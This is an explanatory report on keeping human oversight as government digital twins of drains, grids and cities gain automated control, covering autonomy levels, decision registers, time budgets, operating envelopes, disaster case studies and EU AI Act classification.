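# Human oversight when government digital twins move from planning to automated control

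## What a government digital twin is and what changes when it can act

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, such as a pumping station, a power grid or a whole city, that is kept up to date with live data from that system. Under the strict definition, a digital twin must also be able to send commands to the system's equipment. Governments and public utilities use digital twins mostly to test plans, such as by predicting which streets a heavy storm would flood, where traffic would go if a bridge closed, or whether the local grid could take the output of a new solar farm. Some are now connecting these models to signals, pumps, gates and power stations, so that the model's output changes equipment or operations, with or without a person's approval. Such a twin is a connected twin, and the person on shift who supervises it is its operator.

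*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) traces the digital twin to the "living models" of NASA's Apollo programme in the 1960s, simulators that used a continuous stream of data to assess a spacecraft's health. According to *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Michael Grieves presented a version for manufactured products at the University of Michigan in 2002, and a NASA roadmap defined the term in 2010. The Apollo simulators could not control the spacecraft. When Apollo 13 failed in 1970, engineers on the ground tested recovery plans on them, argued over the results and radioed instructions to the crew.

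"Command and control" also has a military meaning. *Principles into Practice*, a text on AI in the armed forces, uses it for a setting in which a machine interprets a person's strategic guidance and carries it out. This report is about civil infrastructure: roads, drains, power grids, airspace and cities.

### Model, shadow and twin

A buyer can learn little about what a system can do from the name "digital twin". The usual classification comes from Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), who reviewed the literature on twins in manufacturing and sorted it by the direction in which data flow without human help. In a digital model, no data flow automatically, so people enter the data and act on the results themselves. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the real system to the model, but no commands flow back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways. For example,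 an engineer who loads last year's sewer survey into a simulator has a digital model of the drains. The model becomes a shadow when rain gauges and level sensors feed it every minute, and a twin when its output also sets the speed of the pumps automatically.

Liu and David define a digital twin strictly, as a real-time computational reflection of a system that is sufficiently realistic and able to control that system. This excludes monitoring software, which has no control and usually no central model, and simple automatic controllers such as thermostats, which have no model of the building. Liu and David acknowledge that everyday usage is looser, and people in industry and research now call shadows and even plain models "twins". *Missing Dimensions* (2026) argues that automated control is not essential to a twin at all. A city that signs a contract for a digital twin may therefore receive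 a three-dimensional map, a live dashboard or a controller. To find out which, its engineers have to check whether the model has any way to control the equipment.

A twin may have such a path without permission to use it. *Infonomics of Autonomous Digital Twins* (David and Bork, 2024) classifies twins by human as well as technical factors, and distinguishes what a twin can do from what it is permitted to do. This gives two intermediate classes. A human-supervised twin can control the equipment but isn't permitted to. Liu and David, who summarise the scheme, say people would have to trust the twin more before it could move to full automation. A human-actuated twin can't control the equipment, although the job calls for it, so it issues work orders that people carry out.

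Anyone judging an arrangement's safety should know whether the twin is human-actuated or human-supervised. A human-supervised twin may need only a changed setting to become automatic, whereas a human-actuated twin needs somebody to buy and install motors, valves or communication links, which takes a budget and a project that colleagues will notice. The work order also adds a safeguard, because a crew that drives out to a valve will see the site before turning it.

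People still do much of the work of connecting a twin to the real system. In *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation* (2023), an interview study, two practitioners said that a person had to act on the real system based on what the screen showed. Three had worked on twins with no direct connection, where people transferred the data by hand. Research designs tend to be more automated. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 studies of twins working together and classed 66 as full twins, six as shadows, four as human-supervised, three as human-actuated and one as a model. These are research systems, not public services, and there is little evidence that they would be reliable in service. Reliability was raised as a concern in 41 of the studies, and three validated it.

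### How a twin controls equipment

A connected twin that acts by itself works in a continuous loop. For example, a town's electricity network might have solar panels on many roofs. On bright days the panels push the voltage up, and in much of Europe the upper limit for a household supply is 253 volts. The other figures in this example are invented.

1. Sense. Meters at the substation and in some of the houses report voltage and current. At noon the last meter on one street shows 249 volts.
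2. Estimate the present state. The meters cover only some points, and a few readings arrive late or wrong. The software combines them with a model of the cables and transformers and works out a voltage for every house. The highest comes to 251 volts, at a house with no meter.
3. Predict. A bank of cloud is moving off, so the panels will soon produce more. If nobody intervenes, the model gives 255 volts at ten past twelve.
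4. Choose. The software simulates several remedies. Solar inverters and batteries can supply or absorb reactive power, which shifts the voltage while delivering no net energy. Switches can send the power by another route. The software discards any remedy that would overload a cable and ranks the rest by a rule that people wrote beforehand.
5. Act. A command goes out to the inverters.
6. Measure again. The model had predicted that the command would hold the voltage at 250 volts. The new readings point to 252, and the loop starts over from there.

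Because every round begins with fresh measurements, a twin can work with a fairly rough model. An error of two volts shows up within minutes, and the next command can correct it. Fresh measurements don't help when the meter is wrong. If it reads six volts low, the voltage will appear to be within the limit in every round while the houses are over it. The gap between the predicted and the measured voltage is also hard to interpret, because the model may be wrong, the sun may be stronger than forecast, or the command may never have reached the inverters. Each of these calls for a different response.

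### Planning and control with the same model

The same model of cables and transformers can also be used for planning, which is slower. Suppose a developer proposes a solar farm on the edge of the town. Planners add the farm to the model, simulate a year of weather, assess the costs and risks, and show the results to the people who have a say. Liu and David describe this as a use of grid twins in the design phase, and note that the models engineers build at that stage become the main components of the later operating twin. Planning takes weeks, and the model doesn't operate any switches during that time. Once the model runs on live readings and sends commands, there are only hours to decide how to schedule batteries for the evening, and minutes or seconds to decide how to hold the voltage.

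In planning, a mistake in the model does little harm. If the records omit a transformer, the model might show one street at 270 volts. The planner has time to notice that this is odd, and a colleague who knows the street may say it has never had such trouble. They correct the record and run the model again, having lost an afternoon. When the model controls the equipment, the same omission produces a command that goes out before anyone can review it. By the time anyone notices, the inverters have responded and the voltage has changed, so the next round of the control loop starts from the altered network. An operator can reverse some actions within minutes, but cannot recover water that a gate has released into a river.

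Slow planning work gives people time to pause, hear a colleague's doubts and discard a simulation run. Planning offices seldom record these checks as safety measures. A project that speeds up the work by removing that time also removes the checks, and this can happen without anyone deciding they were unnecessary.

Speed is nevertheless the reason for making the connection. Liu and David describe grids in which thousands of households both draw and supply power, with flows that vary with the weather, the tariff and the state of home batteries. No control room could work through such a network by hand every few minutes. In their account of live voltage regulation, the twin simulates the remedies, but operators still identify the most effective one. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they describe a closed loop that adjusts the grid automatically. Both arrangements are control rather than planning,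 but the operator's role is very different in each.

### The steps from planning to unsupervised action

It helps to set out the intermediate arrangements as a ladder.

| Rung | What the twin does | How equipment comes to move | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Simulates options, often with stored data | It does not; people may later build or change something | Outside live operations, with weeks to decide |
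| Monitoring | Displays the present state from live data | Operators use their ordinary controls | Makes every decision |
| Recommendation | Ranks possible actions | Operators carry out the action if they agree | In the loop |
| Approved action | Prepares a command and holds it | The twin sends the command after a person approves | In the loop |
| Action under supervision | Sends commands by itself | The twin acts while a person watches | On the loop |
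| Action without supervision | Sends commands by itself | The twin acts and nobody is watching | Out of the loop |

Researchers have proposed similar ladders with different levels. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) has five: standalone, descriptive, predictive, prescriptive and autonomous. A prescriptive twin produces ranked recommendations, and an autonomous one executes control actions in real time with minimal human supervision. Su and colleagues have four stages: modelling, mirroring, intervening and autonomous management. They put everything from forecasting to adaptive control under "intervening". These schemes are useful for describing technical progress but too coarse for deciding who is in charge. They have no separate level for commands that wait for approval, and they don't distinguish between twins that someone is watching and twins that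 run unwatched.

A single rung may also not describe a whole twin. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages based on how people handle information: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, as *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains. In the town's grid, sensing is acquisition, and estimating and predicting are analysis. The utility might fully automate both, have the software propose remedies but not choose one, and leave all switching to its staff. A drainage twin might set pump speeds by itself but need a signature before it opens an overflow to the river.

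Errors do more harm at some stages than at others. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* reports that automatic acquisition and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when they are only 70% reliable. That figure comes from comparing people with and without an aid, and is not a reliability standard for a power grid. The benefit of automated decisions depends more on whether people trust the machine to the right degree, because they have to accept or reject each command it proposes. An operator who doubts a voltage map, by contrast, can check it against other signs and use the parts that make sense.

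The "loop" terms in the table describe a person's role in a decision. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, illustrates them with office systems. With a human in the loop, software drafts a ruling on a claim for social benefits, and an official checks and signs it before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, software continuously screens transactions for fraud while an analyst watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, a building's air conditioning responds to temperature and occupancy without anyone confirming each change. Jose Luis Marín, writing for the portal, considers this arrangement reasonable for narrow tasks with a low risk of error.

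Marín adds another position, human in command, in which people need not watch every action but decide what the system is for, set its limits, audit its results and can suspend it. For a connected twin, much of this work is setting the operating envelope, the limits within which the twin may act without human approval. Someone has to be in command in this sense on every rung, because even a twin that acts unsupervised works within limits that an official approved, or should have approved, beforehand.

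The labels can mislead, because a system that only makes recommendations can in practice determine the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Someone who approves every recommendation without evaluating it does not meet this definition. One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as if it were operating autonomously.

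Its examples come mostly from decisions about individuals, but the rule applies at least as well to a control room, where proposals may arrive every few minutes. A utility that has placed its twin on the "recommendation" rung should compare how often operators reject proposals with how often the proposals are wrong. If operators reject almost none even though some are wrong, the twin is in effect already acting on its own. The EDPS attaches a similar condition to supervision from outside the decision loop, which helps only if operators have enough time to react and an interface that lets them intervene. A voltage correction that takes effect within a second leaves no time to react.

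### Where governments stand in 2026

Dubai has launched two city-wide platforms in quick succession, starting with Dubai Live in October 2025. Dubai Municipality's *"Dubai Live" smart city platform launched* (2025) introduces it as a hub for managing city operations in real time, with data on infrastructure, building work from licence to completion, and transport by land, air and sea. The functions it lists are narrower than the control that "managing" suggests. Mariam Al Muhairi, who heads the municipality's building permits agency, says the platform displays and monitors operations, tracks changes and delivers live analytics, and she calls it a tool for strategic and investment decisions.

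The Dubai Digital Twin Platform followed in July 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses launch of Dubai Digital Twin Platform* reports that it has three-dimensional models of more than 195,000 buildings, 280,000 infrastructure assets and 330,000 public facilities and other assets, along with over 1,500 layers of geographic data. The platform's listed uses are urban planning, infrastructure and asset management, rainfall simulation and decision support. The municipality also signed memoranda with Huawei and the Al-Futtaim Group to extend the practical applications in areas that include "operations".

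Neither announcement describes automatic actuation, in which the platform sends commands directly to a pump, a signal or a gate. On the ladder, Dubai Live belongs at monitoring, and the Digital Twin Platform at planning with some recommendation. Launch announcements are weak evidence of what a system lacks, because they are not written to list missing functions. Still, the government that issued both is eager to advertise its technology and would probably have mentioned automatic actuation if either system had it.

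The government of Singapore launched Virtual Singapore, a three-dimensional model of the entire city-state, in 2014 and completed it in 2022. The mapping behind it began after a flood. The model is usually used for simulations, for example of flooding, wind, noise, traffic and the yield of rooftop solar panels. The consultancy Deloitte writes in a 2026 article on AI in government that crews and controllers can also use it, with data from buses, drains, signals and bins, to adjust routes, schedules and timing in near real time. If that is right, this use is closer to live operations, but people still make the adjustments.

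Some promoters expect twins to do more, among them Justin Anderson, managing director of data and digital at Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation agency for cities and transport. Deloitte quotes Anderson, who was interviewed at a smart-city fair in Barcelona in November 2025, as expecting the twin to change from a representation of the world into a "decision-making, autonomous piece of a broader digital nervous system". In the quoted forecast, he gives no date and names no city that has taken this step. Deloitte itself describes the change more mildly, in terms of "active decision-support systems", which would put twins on the recommendation rung. It imagines that in 2030 operators will supervise coordinated transport, energy and water systems, and it advises governments to define beforehand which decisions a machine may take, which need human review and which must stay entirely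 with people. Deloitte sells advice to governments, and its 2030 scenario describes what the technology might allow.

Automatic control of public infrastructure already exists in systems much narrower than a city. Software helps dispatch Britain's electricity, and a computer can close the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam.

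## Choosing which decisions the twin may take by itself

One twin can make decisions that differ greatly in importance, so a public body that connects a twin has to settle how much it may do without a person for each decision. The body records this in a decision register, which places each decision in one of four categories: automatic within an operating envelope, automatic with supervision, approval required, or human only. Nobody has to watch each action that stays within an envelope. For a human-only decision, a person gives the order, and the twin can supply forecasts but cannot send the command.

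### Listing the decisions

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a city is connecting a drainage twin to its equipment. The twin covers 24 pumping stations and updates every five minutes. Decision A sets pump speeds. Decision B opens an overflow gate, which relieves the sewers by releasing rainwater mixed with sewage into a river. The gate must be open within 12 minutes of a forecast that the sewers will overfill, or sewage will come up in the streets. Decision C closes an underpass and evacuates the street next to it. The twin forecasts flooding there 40 minutes ahead.

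A real twin of this size would have many more decisions, and engineers will find them most reliably by listing every command accepted by each pump, gate, sign and message channel that the twin can reach. A supplier's list of features is a poor substitute because it may leave out a command that somebody added during installation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, recommends an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them.

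Decisions that move no equipment, such as keeping a gate shut, silencing an alarm or changing a threshold, belong on the list because each can do as much harm as a command. One command may also need two entries. For example, opening the gate in a storm has a different deadline and different consequences from opening it on a dry day to flush the channel.

The register should record what the twin is allowed to do separately from how capable it is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that helps run computer services, classifies a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By that measure, a complex system that chooses its own diagnostic queries but can only read data has less authority than a simple controller allowed to carry out one recovery action.

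### Six tests

Time is usually the easiest test to apply. Engineers compare the deadline for each decision with the time a competent person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act.

Reversibility may be the most important criterion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for automating software development and security, ranks it first because an error that people can undo is only a setback. How quickly the error can be undone also matters. The drainage twin, for example, can correct a pump speed within five minutes.

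Any estimate of the worst harm has to include the harm of doing nothing. Opening a gate needlessly pollutes a river, but keeping it shut may flood homes. Warnings can also cause harm whether they are issued or withheld. Michigan Public (2025) cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that false alarms from warning sirens are disruptive and potentially dangerous.

The engineers should then check whether a decision affects identifiable people. Pump speeds affect everyone's drains slightly, whereas an evacuation sends particular households out of their homes. Some of those people may have needs that the twin's data doesn't include. The law also limits some automated decisions about individuals.

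An operator who can't see the conditions the twin is responding to can't judge whether to approve or stop its actions. Before the blackout of April 2025, for example, Spain's grid operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and the amount generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. A screen that shows only the twin's estimate isn't much better than no view, because the operator can only check the model against itself. A camera at the gate, or a level sensor that the twin doesn't use, gives the operator an independent check.

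The last test is whether current conditions fall within the range in which the model has been tested. The answer can change during a single storm, so software has to check it continuously. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes a wastewater treatment twin that can do this. When an operator proposes a change to aeration or chemical dosing, the twin simulates it and abstains if it can't certify the result statistically. Such guarantees generally assume that new conditions resemble the calibration data, so an unprecedented storm could make both the model and the check unreliable.

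Adding up scores would be a mistake, because a quick and reversible decision is still unsafe to automate if the model has never met the conditions. It is better to apply the tests in order:

1. If conditions lie outside the tested range, the twin does not act by itself.
2. If the decision could kill people or force identifiable people to do something, it starts as human only.
3. If the harm is serious and hard to undo, the decision needs approval, provided that a person has time to give it.
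4. If the harm is limited and easy to undo, the twin may act. Supervision is worth adding only if the operator can see the action and reverse it in time.

Serious decisions that leave no time for approval do not fit well anywhere in this order, and the main positions on automation differ on them.

### Working out the time budget

A time budget adds up the steps of the human path and subtracts them from the deadline. For decision B, the operator needs one minute to notice the alert, four to diagnose the situation, two to decide and one to open the gate:

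12 − (1 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 4 minutes of margin

The operator can use the next forecast without losing any time, because it arrives at minute five, just as the diagnosis ends. Waiting for the one after that would mean deciding from minute 10 to minute 12 and opening the gate at minute 13, which is too late. Control room operators naturally want to wait for one more reading, so the register should record how often the time budget allows it.

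Now suppose that a pump fails elsewhere during the same storm. The operator has to work out which readings belong to which event, and diagnosis takes eight minutes instead of four:

12 − (1 + 8 + 2 + 1) = 0

One phone call would then make the approval late. Storms tend to cause several problems at once, so the city should classify decision B by the time available for approval on a bad night rather than a quiet one.

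The times should come from drills and records, because people often misjudge which step is slow. On 4 July 2025 a flood killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that a fire chief asked for a phone alert at 4:22 a.m. and a sergeant approved it one minute later, but the alert did not go out for another 40 minutes. Two dispatchers were on duty, taking calls from people trapped by the water. KSAT (2025), a local television station, found no record of any alert before 5:34, which would put the delay at 71 minutes. Removing the human approval would have saved one minute, but sending the alert automatically as soon as the sergeant approved it could have saved far more.

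Automated controllers also need a time limit for each decision. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways of controlling a sewer system. One was an optimiser that searched for the best pump settings every ten minutes, but each search took more than 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. They had removed its time limit to get a near-ideal result for comparison, but in a real sewer its commands would have arrived too late.

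### How far autonomy should go

The case for automating decisions that people make too slowly is clearest in electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that large losses of generation began at 12:32:57 and that the alternating-current lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected within 24 seconds. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, but staff switched them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

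However, speed alone would not have been enough. Automatic load shedding ran in both countries, but it disconnects customers when supply falls short of demand, and it could not stop a blackout that began with excessive voltage. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the expert panel wants a detailed analysis of how to activate reactive power equipment automatically, with a common European approach where appropriate, which is more cautious than calling for all of it to be automated.

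Other systems make too many decisions for people to review each one. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes software that manages computing work across hundreds of sites and may decide millions of times a day where to run that work. The paper therefore recommends that people define the scope of the software's authority, specify which conflicts must go to a person, and audit the logs.

Automation can also produce better results. Tian and colleagues had two language-model agents read official weather warnings and control seven pumps in a simulation of a real sewer system in eastern China. Across ten past storms, the agents cut the combined volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69.1% to 90.6%, compared with the water-level rules that the pumping stations use now. No person approved the commands. But much of the gain came from starting the pumps before the rain, which the agents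 could do up to an hour ahead, so a person would have had time to approve it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using weather warnings than for removing human approval.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems cope with the kinds of variation found in their data, but infrastructure crises often involve cascading failures that nobody modelled. Drawing on international standards for controllability, they conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time, and where people keep authority over high-consequence decisions. They would allow full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds, but require human supervision for steady operation and human approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. Sharma and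 Pursiainen also caution that stress and too much information degrade human judgement just when the model is least dependable. They base their argument on existing literature and did not test the arrangement.

*Missing Dimensions*, a position paper by Francis Bordeleau and Mark van den Brand, bases the choice on what the twin models, which may include engineered systems, natural systems, individual people and social groups. Automatic control can suit engineered systems because they follow specifications and are largely predictable. The paper argues that a twin should move from control towards advice as it includes more of the other three, partly because people and groups are harder to predict and partly because people are entitled to a say over their surroundings. In the paper's example, a smart building may correct a ventilation fault automatically but should leave individuals in control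 of their own conditions. In the drainage twin, the pumps are engineered, the river is natural, and the residents of the street are both individuals and a group.

All three positions would let the twin set pump speeds, but they differ on decisions that are both urgent and serious. Suppose a gate had to be opened within two minutes to keep sewage out of a hospital. For those who stress human slowness, requiring approval would in effect keep the gate shut. Sharma and Pursiainen assign time-critical tasks to full automation and high-consequence decisions to human approval, so their criteria conflict here. One of their examples of full automation is stopping a cascading power failure, which suggests that they would let the machine act if its designers had built in enough protection. Nobody could interrupt that action, though, so a person could control only whether the system was allowed to run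 at all.

*Missing Dimensions* would treat the effect on people as a reason for the twin to advise rather than act. The argument from personal choice is weaker here than in an office, because a patient in a flooding ward loses more from delay than from not being consulted, but the argument from unpredictability is just as strong.

Authors also disagree about whether people's inability to keep up with a machine is a reason to automate or to hold back. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, uses the term "speed-oversight gap" for machine decisions that outrun human monitoring and may be irreversible before anyone sees them. CISA likewise advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when the time available to act is shorter than a competent person's review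 time, people can't approve each action, so the organisation must either automate without that approval or not automate at all.

Sometimes an organisation can give people more time to decide instead. Dublin is getting a flood-warning system, developed with a decade of city council data, that will issue alerts up to 21 hours before severe weather, according to The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026). A longer forecast is usually less certain, but it can allow time for human approval where there would otherwise be none, and it is worth trying before automating a serious decision.

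### Sorting the three drainage decisions

The register for the invented city would look like this:

| Test | A: pump speeds | B: overflow gate | C: underpass and street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 5 minutes for 24 settings | 12 minutes; a person needs 8, or 12 with two events | 40 minutes |
| Reversibility | The next update can correct it | The gate can close, but the river stays polluted | People can return, but an injury may be permanent |
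| Worst harm | Brief local flooding | A polluted river, or sewage in the streets | Deaths in the flood or the evacuation |
| Identifiable people | None | None directly | Residents and drivers |
| What the operator can see | Water levels and pump speeds | Water levels, the forecast and a camera at the gate | More than the twin, through police and callers |
| Tested conditions | Most storms | A few large storms | No evacuation |
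| Outcome | Automatic within an envelope | Approval required | Human only |

Decision A produces 24 settings every five minutes, or one every 12.5 seconds. An operator with other work to do would soon approve them without reading them. Mistakes are small and the next update can correct them, so limits on the pumps protect the city better than an operator's approval would.

Decision B needs approval because the pollution is serious and permanent, and because a person normally has four minutes to spare. To keep that margin when two events coincide, the city puts a second operator on call during storm warnings, so that each handles one event and diagnosis still takes four minutes. The city must also decide what the twin does if nobody answers by minute 11, the last useful moment for an order because the gate takes a minute to open. Here the twin leaves the gate shut, and a float switch opens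 it if the water reaches a mark on the wall. Some streets may flood first, but the city accepts this because the forecast could be wrong, and opening the gate would then pollute the river needlessly. A city with many basement flats could reasonably have the twin open the gate instead.

Decision C stays with people, but leaving it to them can go badly wrong, as it did in South Korea. In July 2023, 14 people died when an underpass flooded in Osong. *Deadly underpass flooding ‘could have been prevented,’ official inquiry finds* (Daum, 2023) reports that an official inquiry called the disaster preventable. Two hours before the flood, the regional flood control office had asked the local district for traffic control or evacuation, according to *Disputes Among Agencies Over Responsibility* (The Asia Business Daily). The province had the authority to close the road, but investigators found that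 it had failed to monitor the underpass in time.

A written rule does not solve this if people still have to carry it out. South Korea had a guideline that tied the closure of 145 underpasses to the level of the weather alert. In 2020 the city of Busan did not apply it to an underpass that then flooded, as The Asia Business Daily's *Chronic Flooding Area... No Control or Manual Compliance* reports. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that a barrier wired to the alert would have come down. That is a good argument for an underpass alone, because a needless closure only forces drivers to take a detour.

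In the invented city, the underpass is also the street's only exit. Closing it too early would trap people trying to leave, and someone has to judge the order of events from what police and residents report. If the street had another exit, the city could split decision C in two and make the barrier automatic with supervision.

People can keep control of the decision without carrying out every step themselves. If sending the alert took 40 minutes, as it did in Kerr County, no warning time would be left when the first phone rang. The duty officer's order should trigger the phone alerts, road signs and calls to the police at once, through a system separate from the twin.

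Kerr County has since installed flood sirens. *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* (UGRA, 2026), from the local river authority, lists three possible triggers: emergency warnings from the National Weather Service, measured water levels or rainfall, and a manual order from the county. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reports that the plan for activating them was still a "work in progress" on 2 July 2026. When another flood came two weeks later, the county sent 59 phone alerts from 1:36 a.m. and then sounded three sirens as the water rose, according to *Officials* (The Kerr County Lead, 2026), and the sheriff confirmed one death. This outcome is weak evidence that the sirens helped, because residents had already watched neighbouring areas flood for two days. It would still have been safer to decide who or what may set off the sirens before installing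 them.

### Writing the operating envelope

An envelope has to be specific enough for software to check. For decision A, the city might write:

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | Pump speed stays between 30% and 90% of maximum |
| Rate | A change of at most 10 percentage points per update and 30 per hour |
| Duration | No station runs above 80% for more than two hours |
| Combined effect | Total flow stays below the capacity of the treatment works |
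| Data quality | Level sensors at the station and the next one downstream have reported within five minutes and match the model to within 10 centimetres |
| Conditions | Forecast rain is no heavier than the heaviest storm in the tests |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 90 days unless the head of drainage renews it |
| Exit | The station returns to its fixed water-level rules and the operator gets an alert |

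The hourly limit is needed because small steps add up. At 10 points per update, a pump could go from its lowest permitted speed to its highest in half an hour without making a large change. The limit on combined flow prevents a similar problem across the network, where 24 stations could each obey their own limits but together overwhelm the treatment works. The downstream sensor helps reveal when another sensor is faulty. The expiry date forces someone to review the arrangement even if nothing has gone wrong.

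The twin should not enforce its own envelope, because a fault in the twin could then also disable the limit. A separate, simpler controller can check each command before it reaches the pump. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that describes non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. CISA recommends thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control, for example when its output falls below a performance or safety standard.

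The sewer agents in Tian and colleagues' simulation could decide only whether to start pumps early and which ones. The system did not act on their advice until an hour before the forecast rain, and then only if rainfall was increasing or water levels were already high. Otherwise the pumps followed their ordinary rules. These checks limit when the agents can act, but the published description gives no expiry date and no cap on how long an approved action may last.

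Decisions that need approval should also have limits. The operator's approval of decision B could allow the gate to open once for 30 minutes, after which it closes unless the operator approves again. Without this limit, one approval at 2 a.m. might keep sewage flowing into the river until the next shift.

### What should force a new sorting

The outcomes depend on facts that change, so the register should list the changes that require an entry to be reviewed. These include new pumps, sensors or gates. If a replacement motor took three minutes to open the overflow gate instead of one, the margin for decision B would fall from four minutes to two. A new housing estate that drains into the same sewer may take the system outside the tested range. The list should also include staffing changes. If the city cut the night shift and dropped the second operator, the margin would return to zero even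 with the same software.

Every change to the model, even one that looks trivial, should reopen the entries that rely on it, because a small change in the wording of instructions can alter how the pumps run. When Tian and colleagues replaced words in their agents' instructions with synonyms, control performance shifted. The standard deviation was 4.8% of the average in the steadiest of the four language models and higher in the other three.

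A twin may also acquire new purposes. If a drainage model starts to use phone locations to estimate how many people are in the underpass, it now models people as well as pipes. *Missing Dimensions* counts such a change as a form of drift, alongside drift in the data and the model, and argues that detecting it must lead to changes in the twin. The city should go back to the register when this happens, even if the new data only improve a display.

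Near misses, repeated departures from the envelope and drills that run over their time budget should have the same effect. The city can tighten an outcome at once, for example by requiring approval for decision A at stations where a sensor has failed, but it should run new tests before loosening one. If better rain forecasts gave the operator 20 minutes for decision B instead of 12, the operator would have eight minutes to spare even with two events, and the city would have less reason to let the twin open the gate by itself.

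## Legal duties and named authority before the twin is connected

The decision register sets out what a twin may do by itself. Before engineers connect the twin, the public body also has to decide who may switch it on, who supervises it and who may change it. As of late 2026, AI law covers only part of this. The European Union has detailed rules on human oversight of AI in infrastructure, but they do not apply until December 2027, and many twins will fall outside them. Data protection law covers decisions about individuals, so it rarely applies to a twin that sets pump speeds. The main United States memorandum binds federal agencies but not cities. Most public bodies will therefore have to decide much of who does what themselves.

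### Which twins the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of Annex III, one of the Act's lists of such systems, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a particular twin falls under this point depends on how the software works, what it is for and who uses it.

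The EU AI Act covers a twin only if its software counts as AI. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Many twins combine a physical model with a conventional optimiser, which searches for the best settings. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 put established optimisation methods outside the definition, along with some uses of machine learning that only speed them up. A drainage twin built from flow equations and a standard optimiser would probably fall outside the Act, whereas one that had learned from past storms how to run the pumps would fall inside. A mixed twin, in which a neural network forecasts the inflow and an optimiser sets the pumps, is harder to classify. The distinction has little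 to do with danger, because a conventional optimiser with a faulty sensor can also cause flooding.

The twin must also be a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of this term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, performance, automation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety, an exception set out in the new Article 6(1b).

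Suppliers may prefer to describe a twin as an efficiency tool, and the Omnibus gives them some support because its preamble leaves the provider to determine the system's intended purpose. But a twin that sets pump speeds to save electricity, which is not a safety purpose, could still qualify if a wrong speed would put sewage into an occupied basement. The city's fallback rules may matter too, because a failure of the twin may endanger nobody if each station reliably returns to its fixed water-level rules.

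The European Commission tried to clarify the boundary in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the Omnibus became law. The draft is not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists the draft's examples for Annex III point 2. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes is not. Connecting such a platform to the signals would therefore change its legal class even if nobody altered the model.

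Annex III covers the supply of water, so the Commission's water examples do not fully cover drainage. They include AI that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water, but not AI that predicts overflows that only flood streets. The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them in grid data for an operator to check. The Commission's reasoning also varies between examples. It treats the fact that a weak bridge can be managed without a heavy-load sensor as a sign that the sensor is a safety component, but gives much the same fact as a reason to exclude traffic analysis. A utility would therefore be unwise to rely on its twin's resemblance to one example.

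A high-risk twin remains high-risk even if it requires human approval. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft, classification depends only on intended purpose.

The draft adds the condition that the body using the AI must be a designated "critical entity" under the EU's directive on the resilience of such bodies, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same system used by an undesignated body would not count as high-risk on this ground. This could exclude many city traffic departments, because the directive's definition of road authorities leaves out public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work. A designated body need not tell a supplier its status and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its tender.

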